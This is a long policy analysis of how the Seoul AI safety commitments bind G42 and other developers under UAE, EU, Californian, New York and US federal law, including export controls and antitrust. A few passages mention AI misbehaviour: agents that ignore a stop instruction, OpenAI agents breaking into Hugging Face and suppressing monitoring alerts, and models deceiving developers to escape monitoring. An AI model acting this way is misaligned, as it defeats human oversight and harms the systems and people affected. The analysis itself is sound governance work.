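Z.ai answers to a regulator outside the company, whereas G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the UAE's seven emirates. G42 promised in the Seoul commitments to take input from its home government, and its chairman is already part of that government. But UAE law puts little formal pressure on G42 to keep its safety promises. The American government has clearer leverage, because it controls G42's access to AI chips.

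### Who owns and directs the two signatories

G42 started in 2018 under Tahnoon's conglomerate, Royal Group, and its main funding has always come from the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, took a stake two years later. The Emirati radio station Hit 96.7 reported that Mubadala transferred two of its technology businesses to G42 in the deal but did not disclose the size of its stake.

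The American private equity firm Silver Lake then invested $800 million in G42 in 2021, a few months after Mubadala announced a $2 billion investment in a Silver Lake fund. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and remains a minority shareholder. G42 rarely discloses the size of its shareholders' stakes, so it is hard to tell how much of the company the state owns, and "state-linked" is a safer description than "state-owned".

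The Abu Dhabi Media Office named seven people, including Tahnoon, in its account of the G42 board's year-end meeting for 2025. Khaldoon Al Mubarak headed Mubadala and Jassem Al Zaabi headed Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance in 2021, according to Silver Lake's description of the board that year. The other four are Brad Smith, Microsoft's president; Egon Durban, Silver Lake's co-chief executive; Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive; and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel.

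The Technology Innovation Institute is more plainly part of the state. It is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body, and develops the Falcon models, many of them open-weight. If it asked its home government for advice on thresholds, one public body would be consulting another.

### Advice from an owner and customer

The clause on government input makes the most sense if officials can point out risks that a company would rather ignore. A company has a reason to set its thresholds high, because crossing one may delay a product. An official who is also a director shares some of that interest. On a literal reading, a board meeting that Tahnoon attended could count as government input, although nobody outside the company would have questioned the threshold.

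Strictly, the home government is the UAE's federal government, while Mubadala and the Department of Finance belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. This distinction matters less than the one between the US federal government and California would, because Abu Dhabi's ruler is also the UAE's president. Tahnoon has worked at both levels. Fortune (2024) described him as the UAE's national security adviser, and in January 2024 he became chairman of a new council that develops Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

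The state is also a customer. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi's national oil company, ADNOC, signed a multi-year deal with G42 and OpenAI to use AI agents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*. Suppose a test before launch showed that the agents sometimes ignored an instruction to stop. As an investor in G42, the state would want the deal to go ahead. As the owner of ADNOC, it would want agents that work, but as a regulator it might want a delay. A small group of officials could end up weighing these interests in private.

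Other governments also have mixed interests. The US government buys AI from companies it oversees, and France's public investment bank holds shares in Mistral, but neither government supplies a chairman for these companies.

The word "accountable" has a similar problem, because the Seoul signatories promised to be accountable for developing and deploying their models safely without specifying to whom. At G42, the chain of accountability eventually leads to the state. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes an executive council that oversees its safety work, takes its authority from the chief executive and reports to the board, which Tahnoon chairs.

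The body that oversees G42's safety framework isn't independent of the company either. *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025), a state news agency text carried by Aletihad, named four people who would lead this work. All four were G42 officers, and one, Edelman, was also on the board of directors in 2025.

This concentration of power could make it easier to stop a dangerous project. If Tahnoon decided that a model was too risky to release, a minority shareholder probably could not overrule him. But the public might never learn that anyone had asked him to decide.

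### What UAE law requires

The UAE doesn't appear to have a general AI law like the EU's AI Act. G42's report lists five national documents on AI, and all of them are strategies, guidelines or charters. The laws that do bind G42 were mostly written for other problems:

| Rule | Status | Relevance to severe AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines, 2019 and 2022 | Guidelines | Safety, accountability and robustness as principles |
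| National AI Strategy 2031 | Strategy | Plans for governance standards and testing methods |
| AI and Robotics Guidelines, 2023 | Guidelines | Risk assessment and security testing |
| Charter for the Development and Use of AI, 2024 | Charter | General principles |
| Personal data protection law, 2021 | Binding | Only where a system uses personal data |
| Cybercrime law, 2021 | Binding | Punishes hacking and some online content, not poor testing |

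G42 writes that oversight "lies with the UAE Ministry of AI", but none of these rules appears to let an official fine the company for ignoring a threshold or skipping a review. A regulator could act if breaking a safety promise also broke a law, for example if weak security led to a leak of personal data. If a model gave good advice on making a pathogen, that might not break any rule until somebody used the advice.

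The state can direct G42 without a statute, since officials on the board can push to stop a release or replace managers. The consequences of a broken promise therefore depend mainly on whether Abu Dhabi's leaders care about it. A board can ignore the breach without explanation, whereas a court or regulator in a country with an AI law might have to give reasons for its decision.

### Assurances in return for American chips

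G42's other obligations come from its dependence on American technology. In 2023 American officials worried that the company was too close to China. That December Peng told the press, "We cannot work with both sides", and in February 2024 he announced that G42 had sold its Chinese interests. International Intrigue's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE AI firm after secret US government talks* describes private talks in which American officials offered better technology and threatened more scrutiny. Microsoft's investment followed in April 2024 and gave Smith his board seat.

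Microsoft said at the time that the deal was backed by a binding agreement, with assurances to both governments. It described the agreement as covering both responsible and secure AI development. But the companies did not publish the text with the announcement, so it is unclear whether "responsible" meant testing models for dangerous capabilities or something much vaguer.

The US and the UAE agreed a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department changed its export rules to match, in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud business Core42 can now receive advanced chips and servers without a licence. Freifeld reported for Reuters that several American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, can too.

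American officials wanted two main things in return, both cited in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026): the UAE's commitment to prevent the "diversion and misuse" of sensitive technology, and its promise to match investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. Diversion means passing technology to someone the United States has not approved, such as a Chinese company. An American export control officer works in the UAE to help prevent it.

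The rule mainly controls who gets the hardware. If G42 passed its servers to an unapproved company, that company would normally need a licence. The law firm Steptoe notes that separate restrictions on end users and end uses still apply, so G42 could not simply put the chips into a weapons programme.

But the rule does not require G42 to test its models for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds or protect model weights from theft. Suppose G42 used approved chips to train a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and then published the weights. Commitment IV would be directly relevant, but the export rule would probably not stop the release unless officials could treat publishing the weights as a prohibited end use.

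G42's approval also expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government decides otherwise. Before then, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" or apply again. The Commerce Secretary would decide on a new application after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and would consider the company's record of compliance.

G42 therefore has a strong reason to care what US officials think of it. Abu Dhabi's leaders can direct the company, but the United States can withhold the chips it needs to carry out their instructions. No UAE authority appears to have a comparable formal penalty for a broken safety promise. The US government could also add safety conditions to a new approval, but has announced no plan to do so.

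The US government may not want to use its leverage this way. The Commerce Department also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment company that Tahnoon chairs. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a republished CNBC report, noted that MGX had used a cryptocurrency from a company linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the Commerce Secretary testify about the rule. None of this proves that the investment influenced the rule. American officials also had to consider military cooperation and Emirati money, and they could easily put either ahead of model safety.

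### If G42 became American

The instruction to "become U.S. companies" could change the meaning of G42's Seoul pledge. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, commitment II would direct it to the American government for advice on thresholds. Tahnoon could still chair the company, but for the purposes of the pledge he would be a foreign official.

The export rule does not define what a company must do to become American. If G42 set up a parent company in Delaware while its managers stayed in Abu Dhabi, lawyers could argue about where its headquarters were, and the Seoul text has no test for deciding this.

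In July 2026, G42 was considering bringing in more American owners by selling some shares, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September it was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). New shareholders alone would not change G42's home government, because the Seoul definition depends on headquarters, not ownership.

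### Has G42 carried out its reviews?

G42 published its safety framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, and so met the Seoul deadline. It also made promises about checking its own work. The public record on these is mixed:

| Promise in February 2025 | Record by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | Published on 6 February 2025 |
| Publish transparency reports every year | First report in October 2025; no second one found |
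| Share key safety insights and risk assessments | Procedures described, but no results from tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Have external reviews every year | No published review found |

The October 2025 report contains some useful commitments. G42 assesses a project's risks before development starts, and if it can't reduce them enough, "the project does not proceed". It asks suppliers more than forty questions about their AI. It also has a hotline, run by another company, where staff and partners can report concerns anonymously.

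Much of the rest is only planned. The report states that G42 "will conduct" annual external audits, but it names no auditor and gives no date or findings. G42's summary of the framework allowed six months for the initial setup of governance structures. That work was slightly behind schedule, as the executive council was only "ready to actively engage" eight months after the framework came out.

The report's case study on evaluation covers medical and Arabic-language models, and readers can't learn from it whether any G42 model came close to a threshold. G42 launched a separate public leaderboard for risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology alongside its framework. That could be valuable, but comparing models on a leaderboard doesn't explain whether one of G42's own models is safe enough to release.

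The missing second report is a minor issue so far, since the one-year mark had passed only two months earlier. The lack of a public external review is more serious. On an annual schedule, the first review should have taken place by February 2026. G42 may have had one privately, since it promised to undergo reviews but did not clearly promise to publish them. But METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so confidentiality doesn't rule out publishing at least a partial account.

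### Why bring in SaferAI and METR?

G42 may have worked with outside specialists to reassure foreign partners. When it announced the framework, it named Microsoft, Nvidia and three other American technology companies as partners, and it needed American permission to get chips. Its transparency report also seems to be written for foreign readers. G42 aligns its practices with an American risk management framework and classifies its systems in line with the EU's AI Act, and 92% of its full-time employees had taken a course that covered the Act.

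G42, which has Microsoft on its board, published a framework, while the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, had not done so by the end of 2025. This supports the same conclusion, but only weakly, because it compares just two organisations and G42's managers may simply have cared more about AI safety.

G42's choice of SaferAI and METR as advisers is the best evidence for that second explanation. American officials were worried about Chinese access to chips, and hiring security auditors would have been a more obvious way to reassure them. SaferAI and METR specialise in dangerous AI capabilities, which the 2026 export rule doesn't cover. G42 had also signed a pledge that required a framework, and may have wanted help from people who knew how to write one.

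Both motives probably played a part. A framework can reassure partners as soon as it is published, but a company also needs later reviews to learn whether its safeguards work. G42 has published the framework and one transparency report but no review, so reassurance looks like the stronger motive for now. A critical outside review, published before the chip approval expires in April 2027, would be good evidence against that view.

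## Can anyone be held to the promise in European or American law?

The Seoul commitments carry no penalty of their own, but several European and American laws attach consequences to a safety framework once a company has written one. In the EU, a framework helps a company show that it manages risks the AI Act already requires it to manage. In California, and from January 2027 in New York, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework. Outside these laws, holding a company to its promise is much harder, because somebody usually has to prove that it misled its customers or investors.

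### A framework as evidence in the EU

The AI Act's strictest rules on general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to cause harm across the EU. A model falls into this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, although the developer can contest this and the European Commission can add other models. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

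Article 55 leaves open how much testing or mitigation is enough, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It sets criteria in advance for how much risk it will accept, and goes ahead with a model only if the risks meet them. Otherwise it has to add safeguards or keep the model off the market. This procedure is very close to commitment IV. The Code also has a counterpart to the Seoul clause on government advice, since a framework must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed.

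Article 55 binds developers whether or not they sign the Code, but those that don't sign have to prove compliance another way. A company that withdrew its signature would lose a convenient form of proof and would still have to reduce the risks.

The Commission's first list of companies that had signed the whole Code, in August 2025, included eight of the twenty Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went far beyond the Act. None of the Seoul signatories from China, the UAE or South Korea were on the list.

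Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company under scrutiny offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, but this power covers only promises made to the Commission, not those made in Seoul.

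The Commission gained the power to fine only four months ago, so it is too early to know how closely it will question a company's own idea of acceptable risk. On paper, EU law covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state's law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

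### Does Mistral have to write one?

Mistral signed the Code but had not published a safety framework by June 2026. Whether that breaks EU law depends first on how much computing power Mistral uses.

Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model from December 2025, uses about 41 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for every token of text. The model would therefore cross the EU's line of 10²⁵ operations at about 41 trillion tokens (6 × 41 billion × 41 trillion ≈ 10²⁵). Mistral doesn't appear to have disclosed how much text it used. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models earlier that year, so Mistral's model could easily be on either side of the line, and a larger successor would probably be over it.

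The Code requires Mistral to write a framework only if at least one of its models has crossed the threshold. Mistral must then send the framework to the AI Office, but it has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral could therefore satisfy the Commission with a confidential framework and still break its Seoul promise to publish one.

Releasing its models openly would not excuse Mistral from these duties. The AI Act relaxes some paperwork for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk. A business that builds a product on one of Mistral's models can complain to the AI Office if it thinks Mistral is breaking the rules, but an ordinary user has no such formal right under this part of the Act.

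### When a broken pledge misleads consumers

EU consumer law offers another route. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects people who buy things for private purposes, and its Article 6(2)(b) deals with companies that break a code of conduct. Breaking a code counts as misleading if the case meets these conditions:

- The company has undertaken to follow the code.
- The commitment is firm, not aspirational, and somebody can verify whether the company kept it.
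- The company indicates in a commercial practice, such as an advertisement, that the code binds it.
- The practice is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision, such as buying a subscription, that they would not otherwise have made.

The Seoul text could plausibly count as a code of conduct, which the directive defines as a set of rules, not imposed by law, for companies that undertake to be bound by it. A company might object that it never undertook to be "bound" by a text that calls itself voluntary. But every code under the directive is voluntary in that sense, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. The second condition causes more trouble, because the clauses differ so much:

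| Seoul clause | Firm? | Verifiable by an outsider? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework by the Paris summit | Yes | Yes |
| II. Set thresholds | Yes | Yes, once the company publishes them |
| II. Take advice from the home government | No, only "as appropriate" | Partly |
| IV. Hold back a model above the thresholds | Probably, though the company's approach "may evolve" | Only with measurable thresholds and reliable test results |
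| VII. Explain how the company keeps its promises | Mostly, with exceptions for secrets | Partly |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders, "if at all" | Yes, but "none" is a valid answer | Yes |

The publication deadline is the easiest promise to enforce and one of the least dangerous to break. Commitment IV matters far more, but a consumer authority could not show a breach without the company's thresholds and test results.

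The condition about commercial practices would probably defeat most claims anyway, because the British government announced the Seoul commitments, and a ministry's press release doesn't count as advertising by Mistral. If Mistral wrote "We honour the Seoul AI safety commitments" on its chatbot's subscription page, the missing framework could support a claim, provided a court also accepted that ordinary subscribers cared whether Mistral had one. Some might, but few people choose a chatbot for its policy on biological weapons. The directive doesn't cover companies that buy from Mistral, because they aren't consumers.

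EU lawmakers have written a stricter rule for promises about the environment. Since 27 September 2026, a company may not advertise its future environmental performance without public, verifiable commitments, a realistic plan and regular checks by an independent expert. The rule applies to a carmaker that advertises carbon neutrality by 2040, but not to an AI company that advertises its promise to hold back dangerous models.

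### California and New York enforce the company's own words

California requires much less than the EU does on the substance of safety, but it enforces a company's own framework more directly. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks.

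The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. The location of the headquarters plays no part in this definition. Alibaba easily has the revenue, while Mistral and Z.ai probably don't, so a Chinese company that never signed at Seoul could fall under the law while a French signatory escapes it. (Collecting a penalty from a company with no property in the United States would be another matter.)

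A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, outside testing and the security of unreleased model weights. The list looks a lot like the Seoul commitments, except that nothing on it obliges a company to stop. SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill from 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut models down, but CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included this requirement.

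However, if a company writes its own rule for stopping into its framework, California can enforce it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation when a developer fails to follow its framework. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Lawmakers added that exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while amending the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

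This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will not deploy" takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by writing "we will strongly consider pausing". The evidence that SB 53 caused the weaker pause promises in recent frameworks is weak. Anthropic changed its wording the month after the law took effect, but it gave a different reason, and OpenAI had made its own promise conditional five months before the governor signed the law. Still, the law probably makes firm promises less likely to return.

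A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul text has a similar rule, but California adds a penalty for not explaining the change.

New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is nearly a copy of California's because Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to align the two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she signed the amendments in March 2026 and they take effect on 1 January 2027. A developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, which is slightly stricter than describing how it "approaches" them. It must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator before operating a frontier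 model there.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | Above 10²⁵ operations, or by designation | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Minimum revenue | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | Depends on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
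| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Private citizens can't sue under either state's rules on frameworks. If an attorney general decides not to act, a user who can prove that a company ignored its framework has to find another law to sue under.

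### Can Washington override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws without help from Congress by signing an executive order that created a task force to challenge them in court. But executive orders cannot override state law by themselves, as the law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out, so the task force has to rely on untested constitutional arguments. One is that laws like SB 53 violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak.

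The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination in areas such as mortgage lending. A win for xAI would encourage a challenge to SB 53 but would not settle it, because requiring a company to publish its own safety policy is rather different from telling it what its model may output.

Congress could override the states, and members have drafted bills to do so. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed suspending state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Late that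 month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act before the November elections. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December, so the state laws stand for now.

The Senate draft would change what companies are held to, as well as which government enforces the rules. Its duty of care would apply regardless of what a company has written in its framework, so American law would depend less on companies' own promises and move closer to the EU's approach.

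### Deceiving customers and investors

American law can also punish a company for misleading people about its safety practices, even if no AI statute applies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has used this power since the late 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of deceiving users about their control over their data. A safety framework resembles a privacy policy in that customers may rely on it even if no law required the company to write it.

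Breaking a promise isn't automatically deceptive, but American courts generally treat a promise as deceptive if the company never intended to keep it or kept repeating it after abandoning the practice. A deception claim would be difficult if a developer promised in 2024 to hold back dangerous models and openly withdrew the promise in 2026. The claim would be much stronger if the developer told customers that it follows its framework while its staff skipped the tests, because that would be a false statement about its current conduct.

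Investors face similar problems. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Courts often dismiss claims about vague statements. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), for example, a federal appeals court found that a health insurer's remarks about its compliance policies were too generic for investors to rely on.

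Shareholders have had more success suing over specific safety statements. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders accused the company of misrepresenting its safety record, including its published injury rates. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. A statement that a model passed a particular test is similar to Massey's injury rates, but most of the Seoul text, with its "severe" risks and "adequate" mitigations, is closer to Cigna's remarks. Shareholders can also sue more easily when a company puts safety judgements in securities filings, as Anthropic did in November 2026, because the company plainly wrote those words for investors.

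California's case against OpenAI will test some of this. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also argues that OpenAI has created a "public nuisance" (in law, conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights) by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

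The nuisance claim helps avoid some limits of SB 53. Under that statute, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of the incidents that developers must report also involve death or injury, whereas the Hugging Face breach was a computer intrusion. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Boone also mentions a later discovery that might fit this exception, that OpenAI's internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, so Bonta doesn't have to choose between the statute and a nuisance claim.

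OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The first part of OpenAI's reply may not help it much, because a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. The reforms could matter more when a judge decides whether a court order against OpenAI is needed. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claims.

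### The federal government starts to control releases

These laws all apply after a company has done something wrong. In 2026 the federal government also began to intervene before release, although it called its policy voluntary.

The new policy began with an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told the National Security Agency to use a classified testing process to set a threshold for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could then choose to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that critics of that draft worried that voluntary review could turn into licensing. A clause in the final order bars reading it as authority for "a mandatory governmental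 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls. A Commerce Department directive blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who wasn't a US citizen, according to CSIS. Export controls can apply even when a foreigner gets access to American technology inside the United States. A public service can't easily check every user's citizenship, which is presumably why Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone. They returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic".

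The clause against licensing didn't prevent this, because it limits only its own section of the order and the Commerce Department's export powers come from elsewhere. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the restriction under pressure and did not think it should become "the long-term default".

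Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, and describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". The term reasonably describes how a leading American developer now has to behave. No statute requires it to ask permission, but after June it knows that the government can take a finished model off the market. The comparison with a normal licence fails in other ways, because a licence applicant can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

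Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does stop them, an American company that follows the framework could be fined in Europe, where the AI Office can demand access to a model and penalize a company that refuses.

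None of this enforces commitment IV. The government's classified threshold concerns hacking, while the Seoul promise covers any severe risk for which the company has set a threshold. A model that is poor at hacking but gives expert help with a pathogen might never reach the government's threshold. Officials can also block a model that its developer considers safe under the company's published standards, so an American company may have to hold back a model without having promised to.

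### Slowing down alone or together

American law allows a company to slow its own work to honour commitment IV, but companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate on slowing progress at the frontier. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people with paid AI subscriptions sued all four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged the "intense competitive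 pressure" not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs object to competitors replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", which they call a "shortcut", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to one company slowing down for safety reasons, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer presents the case as a defence of safety, because he thinks private agreements between profit-making companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

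The plaintiffs will probably struggle to prove an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it hasn't been enough to show that competitors behaved in similar ways, and publicly praising a rival's essay falls short of making a deal. American law also generally protects companies that lobby the government together. Amodei's essay asked the government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them, which suggests that he anticipated the antitrust problem.

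If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, though, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law doesn't allow competitors to decide among themselves that competition is harmful. The four AI companies would therefore want to avoid arguing that competition makes AI unsafe, even though their leaders more or less believe it. Like the OpenAI case, this one doesn't appear to have a ruling yet.

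European competition law raises the same difficulty. The EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", with an exception for those that bring enough benefit to consumers. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. The AI companies might well qualify for the exception, because they say they want to hold back technology that could hurt the public, unlike the carmakers' emissions technology, which would have helped it. But they would have to prove the benefit.

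Signing the Seoul commitments carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on a slowdown, because each company sets its own thresholds and promises to stop at them whatever its rivals do. Newer promises that depend on competitors are harder to apply without antitrust risk. Anthropic's is still a decision by one company, but to apply it Anthropic needs to know how close its rivals are and how good their safeguards are. The obvious way to find out is to talk to them, but an antitrust lawyer would advise against that.

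Regulators meanwhile encourage companies to agree on other aspects of safety. California requires a company's framework to describe how it uses "industry-consensus best practices", and EU officials invited developers to help shape the Code of Practice. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on the best way to test a model for biological risks, California regulators would expect their frameworks to describe it, but customers could sue the two companies there for agreeing to wait six months before their next training runs.

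### One breach, followed through

A hypothetical Californian developer with $20 billion in annual turnover has signed both the Seoul commitments and the Code of Practice. Under its safety framework, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is too dangerous to deploy unless safeguards stop at least 99% of expert testers' attempts to get that help. In February 2027 the developer finishes such a model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but the safeguards stop only 96% of attempts. The company still releases the model in Europe and the United States, writing on its website that it "meets our safety framework", and nobody is hurt.

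The company has broken commitment IV, and nothing in the Seoul text follows from that.

In the EU, the AI Office has the framework and a report on the model, so officials can see the gap between 96% and 99% if the report is accurate. Breaking the Code doesn't automatically breach the AI Act, but the company can no longer use the Code to show that it complied and would have to prove another way that it had reduced the risk enough. The Commission could order better safeguards, take the model off the European market and fine the company up to $600 million. A national consumer authority could also act over the website. It wouldn't need the rule on codes of conduct, because the company made a false claim about its own product.

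California's Attorney General could seek $1 million because the company didn't follow its framework and another $1 million for the false statement. New York's could seek $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for the second. The total would be $6 million, a hundredth of the maximum European fine, although it could rise if a court counted violations by the day or by the user. Either state could add a claim for deception, and California could try its nuisance theory to get an order against the company. If the company's shares fell when the truth came out, investors could also sue, citing a specific false statement.

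Now suppose the company rewrites its framework the day before the release, lowering the standard from 99% to 95%. It publishes the change at once and explains that competitors' models are no safer. In California and New York, the case against the company for breaking its framework largely disappears, because the model meets the new standard. The sentence on the website is also now true, so customers or investors would have a claim only if the company had misled them in some other way.

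The Commission could still act. Article 55 requires the company to reduce systemic risks adequately, and officials could decide that safeguards that fail one time in 25 are not adequate against the risk of biological weapons, whatever the company's framework now allows. The company could still face a recall and the same maximum fine. Under the Seoul commitments, it could argue that its approach had merely evolved and that it had explained its reasons publicly.

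## What counts as disclosure, and to whom?

In the example of the Californian developer, officials in Brussels could compare 96% with 99% only because the company had reported both figures to them. Customers who read its website saw neither figure. The Seoul commitments allow companies to tell officials more than they tell the public. Under commitment VII, companies promise to tell the public how they carry out their other commitments, but they may share some details only with "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

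### The public first, then the government

Under commitment VII, companies publish information by default, with two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", in AGORA's copy of the text. It isn't clear whether the quoted phrase applies to both exceptions. If it applies only to commercial secrets, any increase in risk, however small, justifies withholding information. If it applies to both, the company has to weigh the risk against the benefit of publishing. The second reading makes more sense, because almost any detail about a model's dangerous abilities would help some attacker a little.

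On either reading, the company makes the decision itself. If Z.ai gave the Cyberspace Administration of China a complete account of a model's risks but told the public only that it had finished its assessments, it could argue that every detail it left out was dangerous or commercially sensitive. It could add that it had shared those details with its home government, as the clause recommends. Anthropic could defend a heavily redacted report in the same way. Outsiders would struggle to refute either company without seeing the withheld information.

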